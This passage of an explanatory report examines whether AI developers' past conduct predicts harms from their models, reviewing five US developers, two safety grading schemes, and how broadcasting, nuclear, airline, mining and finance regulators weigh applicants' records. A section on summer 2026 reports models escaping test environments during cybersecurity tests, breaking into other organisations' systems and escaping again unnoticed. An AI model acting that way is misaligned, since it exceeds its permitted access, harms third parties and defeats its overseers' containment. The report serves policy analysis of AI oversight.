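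Independent investigations could fill some of the gaps, but the US government dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, while they were studying Chinese hacks of American phone companies. Outsiders learned of Microsoft's ten years of tolerated failures from memos that Reuters reviewed. Without those memos, the public would have had little more than the company's explanation that an undetected defect had appeared in July.

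## What do the records of AI developers show so far?

AI developers have short safety records, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from lawsuits, leaks and the developers' own reports. The five American companies that have attracted the most scrutiny are OpenAI (ChatGPT); Anthropic (Claude); Google DeepMind (Gemini); Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok), which is now part of SpaceX. As with BP and Boeing, what was public before the harm matters. Many of the reported offences and harms are still allegations.

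### xAI

xAI has the clearest case of possible regulatory evasion. In June 2024 it began running gas turbines to power a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It operated as many as 35 of them without permits and applied for permits only about six months later, according to E&E News' *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. Officials said an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days. An environmental lawyer replied that no such exemption existed for turbines, and that the 364 days were over anyway, as Fortune (2025) reported. xAI said it took its commitment to the community and the environment seriously. In July 2025 the county approved 15 turbines, and it stated that xAI had met all applicable rules, according to the Tri-State Defender.

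xAI then installed more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's regulator had told it that they needed no permits because they were temporary and sat on trailers. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights group, sued, alleging that xAI had installed 27 turbines illegally. By June there were 57, and the Justice Department had asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). On October 30 the judge let it continue and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources", as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reported. xAI argued that it had relied on the regulator, and the judge agreed that the regulator had told it so, but she said the court did not have to follow the regulator's view.

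The dispute over xAI's Memphis turbines looks more like Uber's dispute over its California permit than Massey's deception of mine inspectors, because local officials knew about the turbines and accepted them. Still, a forecaster who took the turbines as a bad sign in spring 2025 would soon have felt vindicated. In July, Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic comments, for which xAI apologised. That month xAI also released Grok 4 without a safety report, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to be open about its risk assessments. An adviser to the company said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI published a report in August.

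The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days from late December 2025, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok and that it would refuse to produce anything illegal. In January xAI announced new restrictions. The European Commission opened an investigation. In December 2026, Vergnolle was still asking in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) whether the investigation would lead to meaningful enforcement.

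The turbines did little to predict this danger, and there were much better warnings. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) reports, from documents and interviews with former employees, some of them anonymous, that safety staff at X, the social network that hosts Grok, had repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. xAI's own safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. From that spring, one worker saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok had agreed to about 90% of them. Musk and xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions.

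Outsiders could have seen some of this too. In June 2025, six months before the images appeared in large numbers, a post about Grok undressing women in photographs drew more than 27 million views. A regulator who tested the product that summer would have found the hazard without knowing anything about the company's air permits.

Musk's wish for xAI to catch up quickly with its rivals could still explain both the turbines and the images, since he was closely involved in both the company and its chatbot. When one person runs a company so directly, haste in building a power plant may be better evidence of haste in releasing a product than it would be at BP, but this is a guess based on one company.

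### OpenAI

Questions about OpenAI's candour began before most of the harms that people now attribute to ChatGPT. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and a law firm's review later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said that he had not known about the threat to their shares and that the company had never carried it out. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise.

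If such agreements make a company dangerous, it is probably by discouraging people from talking about hazards, but in the best-known case employees did speak up. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the killer's conversations with ChatGPT and recommended telling the police. OpenAI banned the account eight months before the attack but did not tell the police, and the killer opened another account. The company at first said the account had shown no credible or imminent plan. Altman later apologised and promised to refer more cases to the police. If the reports are right, the problem was how managers responded to a warning, as it was on the night before the Challenger launch.

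Other cases concern what ChatGPT told its users. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards in the months before his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. Florida opened a criminal investigation over advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave to a gunman at Florida State University, and in June 2026 the state sued OpenAI. The company says ChatGPT was not responsible for the shooting and gave only widely available factual information.

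All of this came after the exit agreements, so the timing is consistent with the agreements predicting it. But nothing in these cases connects the harm to how OpenAI treated people who left. The Raine family's allegation that OpenAI removed a safeguard would, if true, be far more useful to a regulator than the exit agreements, because the removal would directly affect later users.

### Meta and Google

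Meta may be the best example of a developer whose earlier conduct pointed to the kind of risk its AI would later pose. New Mexico sued it in December 2023, alleging that its social networks endangered children. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the examples were mistakes that conflicted with its policies, and removed them. Court filings made public in January 2026 alleged that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had approved minors' access to romantic chatbots despite warnings from staff. Meta accused the state of "cherrypicking documents". A jury later ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms.

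Someone who read the 2023 complaint and expected Meta to be careless about children in its next product would have been right about the chatbot rules. The complaint and the rules involved the same company, leadership and potential victims. But the rules are further evidence of conduct and don't show how many children the chatbots harmed. The verdict doesn't show that either, because the case was mainly about social networks and Meta had asked the judge to keep chatbots out of the trial.

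In 2023 Google promised to publish safety reports for its most powerful models, but it released one of those models in March 2025 weeks before publishing the report. In February 2026 it released an upgrade to Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that more than doubled the score of the underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro, on a difficult reasoning test. Google's own policy called for a new risk evaluation after a material improvement. A spokesperson said the old evaluation still applied, then added that Google had done further tests. A week later Google released a newer model. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher says this release suggests that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along.

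The harms that people attribute to Google's AI have no clear connection with those reports. In March 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that Gemini had driven his adult son to suicide in October 2025. Google replied that Gemini had identified itself as an AI and referred the man to a crisis line many times. The son died before Deep Think was released, so that release could not have served as a warning. Google also settled several families' lawsuits over Character.AI, a chatbot company founded by former Google employees, but maintained that Character.AI was a separate company that ran its own models.

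### Anthropic

Anthropic's largest legal settlement had little to do with safety. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A judge had ruled that training AI on books was lawful but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic would look worse than OpenAI if companies were ranked by the size of their penalties, but nobody has shown that a company that pirates books takes more risks with dangerous models. Meta, which has had many more years in which to incur fines, would look worse still because it agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over privacy violations.

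Anthropic's changes to its safety policy relate more directly to the hazard. The original policy said the company would pause development if a model became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its chief scientist said it couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had put great pressure on the company to declare its models incapable of dangerous things, though he did not think the company had given in. Gallagher adds that Anthropic had written a second, less detailed policy to satisfy a new California law, so the more detailed one was never legally binding.

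Publicly weakening a promise is different from secretly breaking it. It also does little to distinguish developers, since the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

Hackers have also misused Anthropic's products. In September 2025 the company detected what it called a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. It banned the accounts, notified victims and published a report, which some security experts found too short on detail to verify. Press reports have also suggested that the US military may have used Claude in targeting before a strike on an Iranian school that killed at least 175 people. As of the institute's report, Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied this, and the military was still investigating. Both episodes came before the February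 2026 policy change or within weeks of it, so they can't be used to judge its effects.

### The summer of 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had escaped their test environments during cybersecurity tests and broken into other organisations' systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic did not notice at first. After OpenAI staff cleaned up the system affected by a first escape, the models escaped again within days. The company learned of the second escape only when another AI firm announced that unknown AI models had hacked it.

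OpenAI delayed a new model and said it was strengthening its security. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests and called for shared standards. Critics said basic precautions, such as watching the tests more closely or disconnecting them from outside networks, could have prevented the escapes or revealed them earlier. Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after supporting Altman's removal, blamed haste at both companies.

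Some earlier conduct at OpenAI did point towards this danger. In February it had released its first model with a "high" rating for cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's policy required safeguards to stop a model with that rating from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the policy was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. A regulator who followed that dispute would have been right to ask how OpenAI contained its most capable hacking models.

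The same question was also worth asking at companies without such a dispute. Anthropic's three break-ins and Meta's one all followed the same mistake by a contractor, Irregular, which had left the tests connected to the internet. The four events are closer to one failure than to four independent ones. As with Takata's airbags, they depended on a supplier as well as on the conduct of the companies that hired it.

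### Two attempts to grade the developers

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned eight broad commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models, and looked for the answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. xAI had not signed the commitments.

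A company could keep its word and still score low, because it got no credit if the researchers found no public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require it to publish any. Companies averaged only 17% for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but describing such protections in detail could help thieves. The researchers also gave credit for good steps even when a company did the opposite as well, so a high score does not guarantee that a company kept its word. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection groups. Its chatbot rules became public eight months after the period the study covered.

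The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, assesses companies more broadly. For its summer 2026 index, staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The experts judged for themselves which of the 37 indicators mattered most. A company's overall score is the average of its six grades, with an A worth 4.0.

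| Company | White House commitments met, end of 2024 | Index grade, winter 2025 | Index grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Did not sign | D | F (0.65) |

The two sets of grades are similar, but both depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company that publishes many detailed documents tends to do well in each. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor safety from poor disclosure. It also warns that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differ from how the companies behave, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

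The experts' own views may matter too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of them are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral, the French developer that came last, objected that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards.

### Did the incidents follow the grades?

The experts already knew about the image scandal when they graded companies for the summer index, which gave xAI the lowest grade of the five American companies. They gave xAI an F for current harms, and some cited the images as a reason. Using that grade to explain the scandal would be circular, just as it would be to use BP's fines for Texas City to explain the accident there.

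The winter 2025 grades are a fairer test because they came out weeks before the scandal. They ranked xAI fourth of eight companies, ahead of Meta but well behind the top three. xAI fell to seventh of nine only after the scandal. Two of the five American companies had a D in the winter grades, and one of them, xAI, had the worst scandal of the winter. Even if the grades had no connection with harm, the worst scandal would involve one of the two D companies two times in five.

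Leaving out the grades for current harms also reduces the circularity. Averaging the letter grades in the other five areas puts the American companies in the same order as before. These remaining grades are mostly ratings of policies, tests and openness, and researchers would have to compare them with events after June 3 to find out whether they predict harm.

The first such events did not match the ranking. The escapes began before that date but became public afterwards. They involved the index's top two companies and Meta, which ranked fourth. No such incident came to light at xAI. The experts had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, and its models escaped during the kind of testing that earns a good grade in that area.

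This doesn't show that higher grades make a company more dangerous. A developer that never tests whether its models can hack can't have one escape during such a test, though its customers may discover the ability later. The companies with the most capable models also have a harder job containing them. The public knows about these incidents largely because the developers disclosed them. OpenAI missed an escape for weeks, so a company with only a few safety staff could miss one altogether.

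The written findings in the index were more useful than its grades, because an inspector could have acted on the advice in them but could not tell from a C where to look. The institute noted that outsiders had finished testing OpenAI's models only after a period of broad use inside the company, and it recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand. It published that advice in July, about when the escapes were becoming known.

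### Why the record cannot settle the matter

With only five companies, any pattern that isn't almost perfect is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose researchers rank the companies by conduct and again by later harm. There are 120 possible orders, so the two rankings would match exactly by chance once in 120 times. They would match exactly or with one neighbouring pair swapped five times in 120, or about 4%. A real but modest link, like those in trucking or workplace surveys, would rarely produce a match that close.

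The companies also have very different numbers of users. Suppose one chatbot has 800 million users and contributes to one serious injury a year for every 20 million of them, while another has 40 million users and contributes to injuries at three times that rate. The first would contribute to 40 injuries a year and the second to six, so the safer chatbot would probably appear in far more news reports and lawsuits. ChatGPT appears in so many lawsuits partly because so many people use it, but without figures on use, nobody can say how much of the difference between companies that explains.

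The harms linked to the companies also have little in common. A fake sexual image, a suicide after months of conversation and a break-in at another company are all serious, but there is no obvious scale for comparing them. For most of the deaths in the lawsuits, courts have not established that a chatbot was the cause, and a settlement, such as Google's over Character.AI, may end a case without deciding that question. None of the five companies has had the kind of disaster that most worries safety researchers, such as an AI system helping someone to cause an epidemic, so the records contain no examples of the outcome that a licensing authority would most want to predict.

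Models also change faster than anyone can grade them. The summer index examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but both companies had announced more capable models before the index came out. A company's practices can change too, sometimes within months. xAI began hiring more safety staff after the image scandal, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause about two and a half years after making it.

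No published study seems to have tested whether a developer's wider conduct predicts how many incidents its models later cause. Researchers could test this with public databases of AI incidents, but those rely heavily on press reports, which introduces detection bias. Researchers would also need to know how many people used each model, what they used it for, and how hard each company looked for problems. Developers publish little of this in a comparable form.

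## How do licensing authorities in other industries weigh an applicant's past conduct?

Licensing authorities have judged applicants by their records for decades, without much evidence on how well those records predict accidents. Five of their tests of past conduct apply to American broadcasters, nuclear plants, airlines and surface coal mines, and to people in responsible jobs in British finance. Broadcasting poses little danger, but it is included because its regulator has spent longer than most considering whether misconduct in one matter is evidence about another.

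| Test | Which conduct counts | Must someone have proven it? | How long it counts | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US broadcasters | Deceiving the regulator, breaking its rules, any felony, some competition offences | Usually | Generally ten years, with recent conduct weighing more | Refusal or loss of licences |
| US nuclear plants | Compliance, response to breaches, candour | The regulator holds its own hearing | No fixed limit, but later improvements count | Refusal or loss of the licence |
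| US airlines | Safety violations, fraud, felonies, competition offences | No, applicants must report pending cases | Ten years for most charges | Refusal, limits on operations, revocation |
| US surface coal mines | Uncorrected environmental violations, or a pattern of wilful ones | An official notice is enough, but a pattern requires a hearing | Until corrected; no limit for a pattern | No new permit |
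| UK finance staff | Dishonesty, rule breaches, some private conduct | No, though convictions and official findings matter most | No fixed limit, but older conduct weighs less | Refusal, withdrawal of approval or a ban |

### Which conduct counts

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, has tried both broad and narrow tests. In the 1970s and early 1980s it could consider any type of misconduct, and its hearings covered matters as remote from broadcasting as foreign bribery, according to Broadcast Law Blog. In one long case, RKO General's parent, General Tire, had admitted many kinds of corporate misconduct, and the FCC refused to renew RKO's television licences in Boston, Los Angeles and New York. In *RKO General Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*, an appeals court rejected most of the FCC's reasons, but RKO still lost the Boston licence because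 it had withheld evidence about its parent during the licensing case.

In 1986 the FCC narrowed its test to breaches of its own rules and a few kinds of outside misconduct, such as lying to another government agency. In 1990 it decided that this was too narrow and made every felony relevant. The wider test can cover crimes with no obvious link to broadcasting, as the D.C. Circuit's *Contemporary Media, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000) shows. Michael Rice, who owned five radio stations through three companies, was in prison for sexually abusing five children. His companies argued that the crimes had nothing to do with radio. The court rejected this argument because the FCC depends on broadcasters to report honestly about themselves, and a man who would commit such crimes might well disobey its rules.

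The court thought the companies had confirmed this by falsely telling the FCC that Rice no longer had any role in running the stations. But companies trying to save their licences while their owner faces prison have an unusually strong reason to lie, so the case is weak evidence of how honest they would otherwise have been. The companies' lawyers conceded that deceiving the FCC was enough by itself to justify revoking the licences.

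Nuclear regulators have asked for a closer connection between past conduct and the hazard. In the 1970s, Houston Lighting & Power began building two reactors, the South Texas Project, near Bay City, Texas. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of Houston Lighting & Power Company* (1985) recounts that over about six years its staff carried out more than 70 inspections and investigations there and issued more than 40 notices of breaches. A special investigation then found 22 more breaches and confirmed that quality inspectors had been harassed and intimidated.

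The board hearing the licence application considered only character traits relevant to building or running a nuclear plant. It examined how well the company had complied with nuclear rules, what it did after a breach, and whether it had been candid with the regulator. An appeal board approved this approach. Harassing an inspector matters a great deal under this test, because inspectors look for bad welds and concrete before the reactor starts.

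Airlines face a test that falls between these two. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Information Packet on How to Become a Certificated Air Carrier* (2012) lists three criteria: whether the managers are competent, whether the company has enough money, and whether its owners and managers are likely to obey the law. The department calls the last of these "compliance disposition". It looks for past safety violations, consumer fraud, and anything else suggesting that the applicant would ignore the rules. The Federal Aviation Administration separately checks whether the airline can fly safely, so the department's test supplements direct safety evidence. The department was still applying all three criteria in 2025.

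When Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) assesses individuals, it considers their private lives as well as their work. Its guidance, *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety*, treats dishonesty outside work as always relevant. Other private misconduct usually matters only if there is a "material risk" that the person will break financial rules, and a remote or speculative risk is not enough. The FCA can also reject someone whose conduct was serious enough to damage public confidence in finance, even if they are unlikely to repeat it.

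That last ground is unrelated to forecasting. An authority may reasonably bar a person convicted of a terrible crime from a position of trust, but it should not call that decision a safety measure. The same caution applies to the FCC's treatment of felonies. By contrast, the nuclear test's focus on closely related conduct fits the evidence from trucking, where unsafe driving violations predicted crashes and missing paperwork mostly did not.

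### Proof, age and disclosure

The FCC generally waits for a court or another authority to establish outside misconduct. It once renewed the licences of a broadcaster whose owner had been charged with possessing child pornography, because the court had put him on probation without entering a conviction. Airline applicants, by contrast, must report pending enforcement cases and formal complaints even if they believe they are innocent, along with any charge of fraud, felony or unfair business practices in the past ten years. The FCA's *FIT 2.1 Honesty, integrity and reputation* even lists having been interviewed in an investigation as a relevant matter.

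Waiting for proof protects innocent applicants, but the proof may come too late. Boeing admitted deceiving its regulator only after two crashes, and the full extent of Massey's concealment emerged only after the explosion at Upper Big Branch. Considering allegations gives a regulator earlier warning but also more false alarms, and it lets a competitor damage an applicant by filing complaints. The airline rule is a sensible compromise because the department can learn of an allegation and investigate it without treating it as true.

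Requiring applicants to disclose past conduct also tests their honesty directly. The Department of Transportation warns that hiding a matter usually does an applicant far more damage than the matter itself. Boston-Maine Airways lost all its operating certificates after its general counsel filed forged financial documents during its licensing case. The airline argued that its other executives knew nothing, but it had also told the department that its two most senior owners and officers followed the case closely, sometimes daily. In *Boston-Maine Airways Corporation v. United States Department of Transportation* (2009), the D.C. Circuit upheld the department's reasoning that the executives had either known of the deception or failed to supervise, and that either would make the airline unfit.

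Licensing authorities differ widely in how far back they look. Coal companies must list three years of environmental violations. The FCC's 1986 policy generally looks back ten years, while the FCA has no fixed limit and gives old misconduct less weight. No single period would suit every case, because an offence caused by a temporary shortage of cash stops being informative sooner than one caused by managers who are still in charge. Authorities would therefore learn more by asking who made the decision and whether they still work at the company than by counting years.

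The FCC does not automatically refuse a licence because of proven dishonesty. Joseph Armstrong, the owner of a small station in Tennessee, had a felony conviction for a false statement on his tax return, and the station had also missed some reporting requirements (FCC, 2023). Although lying to the government is close to the FCC's main concern, the judge let him keep the licence.

### Refusal, repair and conditions

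At South Texas, local opponents of the plant argued that the company's failures before 1980 should decide the matter. The appeal board disagreed, because a licensing decision is a prediction about future operation and the company had since changed a good deal. It had accepted most of the findings, paid a $100,000 penalty and replaced its main contractor. But the board accepted that some faults, such as deliberately deceiving the regulator, could justify refusal whatever the company did later.

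The regulator eventually licensed both reactors, which started operating in the late 1980s and are still running. That is only weak evidence that the company reformed, because most nuclear plants never have a serious accident, and these two would probably still be running even if the company had improved only a little.

The surface-mining law is mainly designed to make companies repair past damage. Under the U.S. Code, a company that owns or controls a mine with an uncorrected violation cannot get a new permit until it has fixed the problem or is fixing it to the regulator's satisfaction. The U.S. Department of the Interior has described this as a way to spur the industry to comply. Such a rule can be worthwhile even if past violations predict nothing, because a polluted stream still needs cleaning up. Only the bar on wilful violators depends on a judgement about character. It applies when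 a company's conduct has caused irreparable damage and shown an intent not to comply.

Blocking permits works best on companies that want to expand. WOAY's *Lexington Coal to “Show Cause” After Chronic Violations* reports that West Virginia regulators said they had suspended more than ten of Lexington Coal's permits, which prevented new mining until the company corrected its violations and paid its penalties. A campaign group said that one violation, first cited in December 2023, was ongoing. A company with little coal left to mine may have no reason to spend money to qualify for another permit.

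Airline regulators often restrict an applicant rather than refuse it. The Department of Transportation usually puts conditions on a new airline, such as a limit on the number of aircraft or a certificate that lasts one year. The airline must show that it is still fit before it expands, and it must report on its first year of flying. These conditions work well when past conduct only weakly predicts future conduct, because the department can watch how the airline behaves while a mistaken approval would affect relatively few passengers.

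### BP's exclusion from government contracts

Governments can also refuse to do business with a company they don't trust. On November 28, 2012, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended BP from new federal contracts, citing a "lack of business integrity" in its conduct over the Deepwater Horizon blowout and oil spill (EPA, *BP Temporarily Suspended from New Contracts with the Federal Government*, 2012). Two weeks earlier, BP had agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter and to obstructing Congress. The suspension covered 25 BP companies, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA lifts post-Macondo contract suspension in agreement with BP* (2014).

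BP sued, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups supported it, objecting to the exclusion of BP and all its affiliates. Their objection had some merit if the aim was to predict each affiliate's conduct, since the Baker Panel had found large differences even among BP's five American refineries. But if the EPA had suspended only the subsidiary that pleaded guilty, BP could have bid through another one.

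The suspension ended after 16 months, days before the government auctioned drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. BP dropped its lawsuit and agreed to five years of safety, ethics and corporate governance requirements, monitored by an independent auditor, PBS reported. Environmental groups criticised the deal because the clean-up was unfinished, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA lifts ban on BP winning federal contracts* (2014).

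The agreement also settled the contracting consequences of BP's 2007 and 2009 convictions over the Alaska leak and the Texas City explosion (EPA (2014)). So the government had grounds for concern about BP before Deepwater Horizon, but it imposed the broad suspension more than two and a half years after the blowout. Even then, BP kept operating its existing wells and refineries. Losing new fuel contracts does not by itself repair corroded pipes, so any safety benefit probably came from the conditions and the auditor.

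### How prosecutors treat unrelated offences

American prosecutors face a similar question when they decide whether to charge a company or settle with it. In September 2022, Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, told them to consider a company's whole record of criminal, civil and regulatory misconduct, including offences unlike the new one. Her memo did not give every offence equal weight:

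- Prosecutors should generally give less weight to criminal cases that ended more than ten years before the new misconduct began, and to civil or regulatory cases that ended more than five years before.
- Recent American criminal cases, and misconduct involving the same managers or the same underlying causes, should count most.
- A company in a heavily regulated industry should be compared with similar companies.

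These are good rules for a forecaster too. The last one reduces the detection bias against companies that attract many inspections.

The Justice Department has since given less weight to unrelated misconduct. Under a policy its Criminal Division revised in May 2025, a company that reports its own crimes, cooperates and repairs the harm can expect to avoid prosecution unless there are aggravating circumstances. The policy's provisions on past conduct focus on recent criminal cases and similar misconduct by the same entity, so an old pollution fine should no longer prevent leniency in a bribery case. In March 2026 the department adopted a similar policy for nearly all its corporate criminal cases.

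The change may have more to do with prosecutors wanting companies to confess than with whether unrelated offences predict new ones. A company with a long record has less reason to come forward if that record will count against it. A licensing authority doesn't need to encourage companies to come forward, because they have to apply to it anyway.

### New companies with old owners

A company's record is easy to escape if its owner can form another company. Chauncey Curtz and Karen Greenwell, lawyers in Kentucky, described in *The Applicant Violator System Under SMCRA* (1991) how coal operators with uncorrected violations formed new companies to get new permits. After environmental groups sued, a court ordered federal regulators in 1985 to build a computer system linking applicants and their owners with past violators. By 1989 the system had cost more than $15 million.

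The regulators treated anyone who owned more than half of a company as controlling it. They presumed the same of directors and of anyone who owned at least 10%, unless the person could show otherwise. Curtz and Greenwell objected that the rules provided no specific hearing on control before the regulators refused a permit. An applicant could therefore feel forced to pay someone else's fines or clean up someone else's mine to stay in business.

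The courts then narrowed the system. In 1997, *National Mining Association v. United States Department of the Interior* held that the law allowed regulators to block a permit over violations at mines the applicant owned or controlled, but not over violations at mines owned or controlled by the applicant's owners. In 1999 the same court let regulators trace violations down through an applicant's subsidiaries, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *National Mining Ass'n v. Department of the Interior* (1999). Crowell & Moring explained that the court did not let them block permits over mines the applicant no longer controlled. These limits protect an investor who once held shares in a mine with violations, but they could also let the owner of such a mine get a permit through a new company. The U.S. Code still requires applicants to list the names under which they or their main shareholders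 have mined in the past five years.

Some trucking and bus companies have also hidden their past by applying as new companies. In August 2008, a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 people. The bus company's owner had run another company that regulators had ordered off the road less than two months earlier. In 2012, the Government Accountability Office looked for new applicants whose details matched those of an older company with a reason to hide its past. It found 1,136 in 2010. Among applicants from 2005 to 2010, 18% of those with such a match later had a severe crash, compared with 6% of other new companies.

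That is a large gap, and the warning is available when a company applies. Company size may explain some of it, because a business that has changed its name may already have a fleet, while a new one may have a single truck. The matches also suggest evasion but don't prove it. Still, a regulator that treated these companies as having no record would have overlooked a group with three times the usual share of severe crashes.

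Assessing individuals, as the FCA does, makes it harder to escape a bad record by changing a company's name. But it can miss faults in the organisation itself. If a plant is poorly maintained because head office cut its budget, replacing the plant manager with someone who has a spotless record will not fix the equipment.

### Protections for applicants

All five systems give applicants some chance to answer the case against them. An airline can reply to objections, and if the facts are disputed, the department can send the case to a judge. Someone the FCA rejects can go to an independent tribunal, which has sometimes demanded a clearer connection between the misconduct and the job.

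The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) banned Jon Frensham, a financial adviser who had been convicted of attempting to meet a child following sexual grooming. A tribunal held that the conviction alone did not make him unfit for financial work, according to the National Law Review, but upheld the ban because he had not been open with the FCA. The FCA disagreed about the conviction and later wrote more detailed guidance on misconduct outside finance, which came into force in September 2026, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Finally*.

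American courts have required authorities to follow their own standards. In *Wilkett*, a court overturned a regulator's decision to take away the transport licence of a man convicted of murder and drug conspiracy, because the regulator had not weighed mitigating circumstances as it had in earlier cases. Published criteria therefore help both applicants and authorities. They show a company what it must do to recover from an offence, and they make it harder for officials to punish a company because they dislike it for some other reason.

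### Do fitness tests improve safety?

There seems to be no good study showing that refusing licences over wider conduct reduces accidents. Refused applicants have no later safety record, so if an authority rejects 20 airlines and the ones it approves have few crashes, nobody can tell whether the rejected airlines would have been less safe. The threat of refusal may also lead some companies to behave better, and their good records would then make checking conduct look unnecessary.

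There is better evidence from financial advisers that past misconduct predicts future misconduct. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to have a new case. About half of the advisers caught in misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year, often at firms where misconduct was more common.

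Even so, a previous offender is unlikely to have another case in any given year. About 0.6% of advisers had a new case in an average year, so the rate for previous offenders, five times as high, is about 3%. If that risk stayed constant, roughly a quarter of them would have another case within ten years. Some of the difference could also be detection bias, since employers and clients may watch known offenders more closely. And the outcome was similar misconduct by the same person, which should be much easier to predict than an accident at a company with thousands of employees.

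England's hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission, has tried something closer to a general safety forecast. To help decide where to inspect first, it combined data such as death rates and staff surveys into a risk score for each hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals). *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Alex Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) compared the scores of 103 trusts with the ratings that large teams of inspectors later gave them. With trusts divided into high and low risk, the scores correctly separated good trusts from poor ones only 47.6% of the time.

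The scores were slightly better at identifying the worst trusts. Of the 13 that inspectors rated inadequate, six had been in the highest-risk group. The published accuracy figures imply that this group contained 27 trusts, so about 22% of them were inadequate, compared with 9% of the rest. With so few trusts, the difference could be due to chance. A regulator that assumed no trust was inadequate would have been right about 90 of the 103, but would have missed all 13 inadequate ones.

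Inspectors' ratings are judgements, and some of the disagreement could come from inspectors' mistakes rather than from the scores. But the commission had recent data on patients and staff from every trust, collected in much the same way. An authority forecasting accidents from old fines and lawsuits would have less relevant information, and would need to show that its forecasts were more accurate.

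## How should past conduct count when AI developers are vetted?

A regulator that refuses licences because of past misconduct will mostly refuse companies that would not have had an accident. Suppose it has records on 100 companies over ten years, or 1,000 company-years. Serious accidents happen in 20 of those years. In 200 of them the company already had a record of misconduct, which the regulator treats as a flag. If *p* is the yearly risk without a flag, and a flag doubles it, then

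800*p* + 200 × 2*p* = 20

and *p* is about 1.7%. The table compares a doubled risk with a fivefold one.

| | Flag doubles the risk | Flag multiplies it by five |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in the 200 flagged years | About 7 | About 11 |
| Accidents in the 800 other years | About 13 | About 9 |
| Flagged years with no accident | About 193 | About 189 |
| Yearly risk with a flag | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| Yearly risk without a flag | 1.7% | 1.1% |

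A doubled risk is close to what the trucking data showed. A fivefold risk matches the figure for financial advisers with a record, though that figure measured further misconduct, not accidents. Even if the flag caught all 20 accidents, 180 of the 200 flagged years would be false alarms.

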